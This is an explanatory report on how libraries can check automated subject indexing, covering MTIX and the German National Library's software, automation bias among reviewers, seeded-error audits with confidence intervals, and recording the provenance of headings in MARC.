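People at the National Library of Medicine still review a third of records, concentrating on what searchers use most, such as clinical trials, systematic reviews, and articles about genes and proteins, according to the Library's *MTIX* (2024). This choice is based mainly on the harm an error would do, and it suits a database whose managers know what people search for.

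The Library also tested MTIX on 185 articles that people had indexed from the full text. MTIX's precision was 72% when every difference from the original indexing counted as an error. Indexers then examined the differences and judged many of MTIX's extra headings to be as good as the original ones or better, which raised precision to 88% but recall only to 69%. Most of the remaining errors were therefore missing headings, which a check of only the headings MTIX supplied would have overlooked.

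The indexers' judgments of the extra headings may have been generous because of anchoring. The 88% would be more convincing if the indexers had listed each article's subjects before looking at the software's answers.

### How the German National Library samples

The German National Library stopped cataloguing the subjects of digital publications by hand in 2010, and software has assigned subject headings to some of them since 2014. The library's *Benchmarking Automatic Indexing* (2025) puts the volume at about 170,000 publications a year. No staff could review all of these, and without the software many would have no headings.

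Librarians check samples of the software's headings. *Automatic Subject Cataloguing at the German National Library* (Poley, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an assessment in which experts graded the headings for 702 publications and found 38% very useful, 30% useful, 22% slightly useful and 10% wrong. The experts also added missing headings, and the corrected records became training data for later models.

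The library can also check the software's choices with little extra work, because some digital books have print editions that a librarian has already placed in a broad subject category. The software chose the same category for 5,289 of 6,571 such books, or 80.49%. These books aren't a random sample and may differ from those without print editions, but the comparison still helps in deciding where people are needed. The software's F1 score was 0.95 for law but below 0.70 in 51 categories, which together held 17% of the books. A library with results like these could let the software classify law books and send books in the weaker categories to people.

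Mergel, Kühler and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Subject Cataloguing at the German National Library* that the library is reviewing whether a partly automated process would be better for some uses. One interviewee said that full automation had not delivered the results the library wanted.

### Articles wrongly indexed under apple trees

Samples are most useful when they show where errors cluster. Wilson's *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* examined all 1,705 MEDLINE records that, as of June 2024, software had given the heading "Malus", the genus of apple trees, without human review. Of these, 135 (7.9%) had nothing to do with the fruit or the tree. In 80 cases the software had applied the heading because of a figure of speech, such as "bad apples" or "comparing apples to apples". Another 50 involved names and terms, including 23 references to the company Apple.

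Almost anyone who read the abstracts would have caught these errors, but a rule that sends reviewers only papers on clinical trials and genetics could miss many of them. A library could also send reviewers any heading that depends on a word with a common figurative meaning.

The error rate was also much higher than average among articles published from 2015 to 2019, where 35 of 63 were wrong (56%), compared with 94 of 1,475 (6%) from the next five years. A random sample of 100 records from the whole set would contain only about four from 2015 to 2019. A library should therefore sample separately from each large batch, language and software version.

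MTIX had indexed 82 of the records, and all 82 were right, but a tool with a true error rate of up to about 3.6% could produce the same result by luck at least one time in 20. The study also began with records that already had the heading, so it couldn't find articles about apples that lacked it. Wilson gives an example from another subject with both wrong and missing headings. In May 2025, an editorial in *Nature Cancer* called "Tackling Metastasis" had headings for football and athletic performance, and none for cancer.

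### Accountability and training

Once a library has decided what people will review, it has to prepare them to do it. Telling reviewers that they are responsible takes little effort, but its effect seems to depend on what they are held accountable for. In a flight-simulation experiment in 2000, Skitka and colleagues made some people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These people checked the automated advice more and made better decisions, according to Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*. A library that asks reviewers only how many records they finished is holding them accountable for the quantity of their work rather than its accuracy.

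Kupfer and colleagues tested a written notice. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants and made three errors for each job. It overrated two people who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". One group received only basic instructions. Another group also read that the dashboard could make errors. A third read that the law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it.

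The notice about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on the choices. People who had read the warning about errors checked more, opening about 15 pages of detailed information for the first job, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. They rated their own decisions higher, but didn't choose significantly better applicants. All the groups averaged more than four right choices out of five, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit. For a library, the exact numbers probably matter less than the risk that a reminder can make reviewers more confident without improving their records.

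Kupfer and colleagues also cite research in which people did better when held accountable for how they reached a decision, but not when held accountable for the outcome. In a library, a senior colleague could pick two or three finished records a week and ask the reviewer where in the book each subject appears. This takes a few minutes, and the reviewer can't answer from the list of suggestions alone.

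Letting people experience a tool's failures may work better than warning them. In a 2008 process-control experiment, Bahner and colleagues let people encounter the system's errors during training. Kupfer and colleagues report that these people later relied on the system less and checked it more. In a flight simulation, people who learned about automation bias and how to guard against it did better than people who were only prompted to verify. Two-person crews were as prone to the bias as individuals.

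In the more recent trial described earlier, though, wrong advice still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. A library shouldn't treat a course as a substitute for time or testing.

Training for cataloguers could use about 20 real suggestions from the library's own tool, including six that experienced staff know to be wrong. Trainees would review them with the books in front of them, then see which errors they had missed. The six should include real headings that don't fit the book, and at least one suggestion that omits a major subject. The library should repeat the exercise when it changes the software, because people may otherwise keep looking for errors that the tool no longer makes.

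### Time, practice and trainees

A librarian at the National Library of Finland told Schumann and Mergel that the suggestions could improve a record "if I have enough time to use it properly". The same librarian often didn't use them because any unfamiliar heading needed another check. Managers can measure how much time is enough by timing a few careful reviewers on each kind of material. If a general book takes 12 minutes and a specialist thesis takes 25, a reviewer can check 150 books or 72 theses in a 30-hour week. When more arrive, the library should review a smaller share of them instead of shortening each check.

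An organisation can also divide a check between people with different knowledge. At the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, students submitting a master's thesis choose from the software's suggestions, and a librarian makes the final check. The student knows what the thesis is about, while the librarian knows the vocabulary. But a student may defer to the software too, so the librarian still needs to look at the thesis.

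To keep reviewers in practice, a library could have everyone catalogue, say, one record in ten from the book alone. No experiment establishes the right share. These records also provide a comparison for audits and can help train the software. MTIX needs many human-indexed examples to learn a new MeSH term, but the National Library of Medicine no longer produces them in large numbers.

Practice matters most for trainees. Members of the working group that Bryant and Dortmund describe pointed out that new staff traditionally learn by creating simple records, the work a tool is likely to take over. Giustini and colleagues report that by 2007 the less experienced indexers at the National Library of Medicine appeared to rely heavily on MTI. A Finnish interviewee would never recommend such a tool to beginners, because they find its hidden mistakes harder to spot.

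It seems sensible for trainees to start by assigning headings without the tool and discussing them with a mentor. Later they could choose their own headings before comparing them with the tool's, and explain each difference. They would begin ordinary review only after they could build headings without help and had caught most of the errors in the training exercise. This will slow down their first months, but a trainee who starts by approving suggestions may learn what the tool usually suggests without learning when it is wrong.

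### Why acceptance rates mislead

Cataloguing software can easily count how many suggestions people accept, so managers may use this number to judge reviewers. Suppose that 90% of a tool's suggestions are right and that reviewers accept all of those. Their acceptance rate is then:

acceptance rate = share of suggestions that are right + share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers miss

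| Reviewer | Calculation | Acceptance rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Catches every error | 90% + 10% × 0 | 90% |
| Catches half the errors | 90% + 10% × 0.5 | 95% |
| Checks nothing | 90% + 10% × 1 | 100% |

When 90% of a tool's suggestions are right, a perfect reviewer accepts 90% of them, and a reviewer who checks nothing accepts 100%, only ten points more. If the acceptance rate rises from 90% to 95%, a manager can't tell from the rate alone whether the tool is now right 95% of the time or reviewers have begun to miss half its errors.

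The figures for MTI are ambiguous in the same way. Wilson cites figures showing that indexers' use of MTI's suggestions rose from 15.75% in 2002 to 62.44% in 2014. MTI's measured precision also roughly doubled between 2007 and 2014, which probably justified much of the increase. Neither measure shows how many of MTI's errors the indexers caught.

Correction rates are also hard to interpret. In *Characterizing curation*, Garlock and Amar-Zifkin (2026) tracked the records added to PubMed over five days. The National Library of Medicine relabelled 1,084 of them from "automated" to "curated", meaning a person had reviewed them. The headings changed in only 23% of these. The other 77% may have needed no changes, or the curators may have missed some errors.

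### A seeded-error audit

A library can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by seeding the tool's suggestions with wrong headings. For a book on the history of Hungarian television, the seeded heading might be "Television broadcasting--Soviet Union". Two experienced cataloguers should look at each book and agree that the seeded heading is indefensible. Errors the tool has actually made are the best source of ideas, because absurd headings are easy to catch and would make reviewers look more alert than they are.

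Suppose a library mixes 20 seeded errors with about 1,000 ordinary suggestions, and reviewers accept 8 of the 20. They have accepted 40% of the errors. With only 20 cases, though, chance could have moved the result a long way. A standard formula, the Wilson score interval (named after the statistician Edwin Wilson), gives a range:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

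Here p is 0.40, n is 20, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which gives a range of roughly 22% to 61%. If reviewers had accepted 40 of 100 seeded errors, the range would narrow to 31–50%.

Some reviewers might have chosen the wrong heading even without a suggestion, perhaps because the book's title is misleading. To measure the tool's influence, the library needs other cataloguers to work on the same 20 books without suggestions. It could split its staff into two groups. One group sees the suggestions for books 1 to 10 and works without them on books 11 to 20, while the other does the reverse. Each book is then catalogued both with and without suggestions, and nobody catalogues the same book twice.

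If the cataloguers working alone choose the same wrong heading for 1 of the 20 books, their rate is 5%. The best estimate of how much the suggestions increased this error is therefore 40% − 5%, or 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 57 points. The tool very probably has an effect, but the audit is too small to show whether it is modest or very large. The interval should be wider if one or two people accepted most of the errors, because the formula treats the 20 decisions as independent.

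The audit can also help estimate how many errors reach the catalogue. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 suggestions include about 100 errors. Reviewers who accept 40% of the errors and all of the correct suggestions let 40 errors through, yet their overall acceptance rate of 94% looks healthy. This estimate holds only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

The audit should include suggestions known to be correct as well as seeded errors, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the errors alone. If reviewers reject 6 of 20 correct headings, they are removing useful work, and pressing them to be stricter would lead them to remove more.

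### How to find missing headings

The simplest way to test whether reviewers notice what a tool leaves out is a blind second cataloguing. Someone lists a book's main subjects without seeing the suggestions or the finished record, and a colleague then compares the list with the record. This needs a separate test because checking whether reviewers catch wrong suggestions can't show whether they notice missing ones.

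*Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer* (Amar-Zifkin and Landry, 2026) describes a test of MTIX along these lines. Screeners see an article's journal, title and abstract, and name the concepts they would use to search for it. Once they agree on a list, the researchers compare it with MTIX's headings. There are no results yet. The method should transfer well to libraries, but the second cataloguer also needs the book, because the summary may leave out a subject.

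The colleague should compare subjects rather than exact headings. Cataloguers also overlook subjects when they work without a tool, so the library again needs records made without suggestions for comparison. Suppose second cataloguers identify 100 major subjects in a set of books. If records that began with suggestions lack 20 of them and records made from the books alone lack 12, the suggestions are associated with eight more omissions per 100 subjects. The person who decides whether each subject is missing shouldn't know whether the record began with suggestions.

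A library can also test whether reviewers notice omissions by hiding a suggestion that it knows to be right, as Levy and colleagues did with medical labels. If the tool suggested an advertising heading for the Hungarian book, the library would remove it and see whether the reviewer added one. This takes less time than cataloguing the book again, but it can't test whether reviewers notice subjects that the tool always misses.

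### Keeping the test out of the catalogue

A seeded error that escapes could spread through WorldCat, so the library should prevent test records from leaving its system until someone has cleaned them:

1. Before the audit, list every seeded error and hidden heading, with its record number, in a file that reviewers can't see.
2. Put a block on exporting those records.
3. When a reviewer finishes a record, save a copy of their decision for the audit.
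4. Remove any seeded error that remains and restore any heading that was hidden and is still needed.
5. Have a second person compare the record with the list before lifting the block.
6. At the end, search the whole catalogue for the seeded headings on those records.

Harvard's *Alma AI metadata assistant DRAFT* describes a suitable kind of block. Records made with the AI tool have a field marked "NO-WORLDCAT", which cataloguers remove when a record is ready to share. A library without such a block could run the audit on copies of records in a test system, although reviewers might be more careful there than in normal work.

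Staff should know that audits will include seeded errors, roughly how often audits will happen, and what the library will do with the results. They shouldn't know which records are involved. The library also shouldn't announce the exact week, because the audit would then measure how well people check when they expect a test. Secret tests would probably capture more natural behaviour, but staff who discovered one could reasonably stop trusting the manager who ran it.

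The results should describe the team, not rank individuals. If five reviewers share 20 seeded errors, each sees four. A reviewer who accepts three has an acceptance rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 95%, far too wide to judge that person fairly. Reviewers should still see their own missed errors soon afterwards, with the evidence from the book. Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors and pointing out the missed ones to keep people attentive, so the audit may also work as training.

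### What result should change the workflow?

The library should decide before the audit what result would make it change the workflow, because afterwards it will be easy to explain away a bad number. For instance, it might set the threshold at a rise of 20 percentage points in the acceptance of seeded errors when suggestions are shown. No experiment shows that 20 is the right figure. A medical library might choose a lower one, and a library that would otherwise assign no headings might tolerate a higher one.

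In the worked example, the difference was 35 points, but the interval included values below 20. Cheap changes, such as hiding the suggestions until the reviewer has written a sentence about the book, are worth making straight away. Before an expensive change, such as hiring more cataloguers, the library should repeat the audit with more seeded errors. The type of error suggests what to try:

| What the audit finds | What to try |
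|---|---|
| Reviewers accept real headings that don't fit the book | More time per record, easier access to the book |
| Reviewers miss invented headings or subdivisions in the wrong order | Automatic checks against the vocabulary and its rules |
| Reviewers don't add missing subjects | Their own statement of the subject before they see suggestions |
| Errors cluster in one language or field | A reviewer who knows it, or no suggestions for that material |
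| Reviewers reject many good headings | Training, or leaving that type of heading to the software |

If the next audit shows no improvement and the library has no more hours for review, the library should review fewer records or publish the headings as unreviewed. A good result can also justify less review, but that requires more evidence. Reviewers who accept none of 20 seeded errors could still have a true error-acceptance rate of about 14%. Before reducing review, the library would need a larger test of its reviewers and a random sample showing that the tool makes few errors on that material.

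The National Library of Medicine's staff said in 2024 that they monitor MTIX continually but have no set thresholds for action, because they don't expect its performance to decline. They test changes thoroughly before introducing them. But the material can change even if the software doesn't. For example, MTIX hadn't learned to assign new MeSH terms, so the Library planned to use simpler word matching for those. A library should repeat its audit when it updates the tool, when its vocabulary changes, and when the books it receives change.

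### Recording where a heading came from

A later cataloguer who finds a doubtful heading will want to know whether a machine suggested it and whether a person checked it. These are separate facts, and a label that says only "AI" records just one of them. The labels also need to apply to single headings, because one record can contain several kinds:

| Heading for the Hungarian book | Source | Check |
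|---|---|---|
| Television broadcasting--Hungary--History | AI suggestion | Compared with the book |
| Television and politics--Hungary | AI suggestion | Found in the vocabulary only |
| Television advertising--Hungary | Cataloguer | Chosen from the book |

MEDLINE's "automated" and "curated" labels apply to whole records, and a person indexed any record with neither label. Searchers can use the labels to find automatically indexed articles, as Wilson did for articles about apples. But the "curated" label doesn't show which headings the curator considered. Garlock and Amar-Zifkin are building a public log of changes because the record shows only that something changed and when.

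For years, library catalogues have had a place to record where their data came from. Most use MARC, a standard format for exchanging records. In June 2012, the committee responsible for MARC approved one of the options in the Library of Congress' *Data Provenance in the MARC 21 Bibliographic Format* (2012) for documenting the origin of data, including machine-generated data. The Library of Congress' *Recording Data Provenance in the MARC Formats* (2021) later discussed either expanding field 883 for this purpose or using subfield $7, a small label that can sit beside the data it describes. Ex Libris' *The AI Metadata Assistant in the Metadata Editor* explains how the company's Alma library software can automatically add subfield $7 to AI-generated fields.

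Labels for AI-generated metadata help other libraries only if they stay in the records that libraries share. Harvard's draft guidance tells cataloguers to verify everything the AI added, but also to remove a note inserted by the tool before they send the record to WorldCat. Harvard can still identify the record as AI-assisted in its own system, but a library that copies it may not be able to. OCLC doesn't block AI-generated metadata from WorldCat, but it has published instructions for recording it.

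When a person has checked a heading that AI suggested, the library can record the check and keep the AI label. If it later discovers that its tool confused two subjects for six months, it will need to find every heading the tool suggested in that time, including those that reviewers approved. There is also a reasonable case for removing the label after review. Bryant and Dortmund ask when AI-generated content becomes simply "cataloger-reviewed content", as happens with records copied from other libraries, and a permanent AI label might make people distrust a good heading. Recording the check addresses this concern by showing that a person has reviewed the heading.

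The label should also give the tool's version. MEDLINE's labels don't distinguish MTIX from the software it replaced, so Wilson had to separate their records by indexing date. Giustini and colleagues later attributed all 135 apple errors to MTIX, although all 82 records that MTIX had indexed were right.
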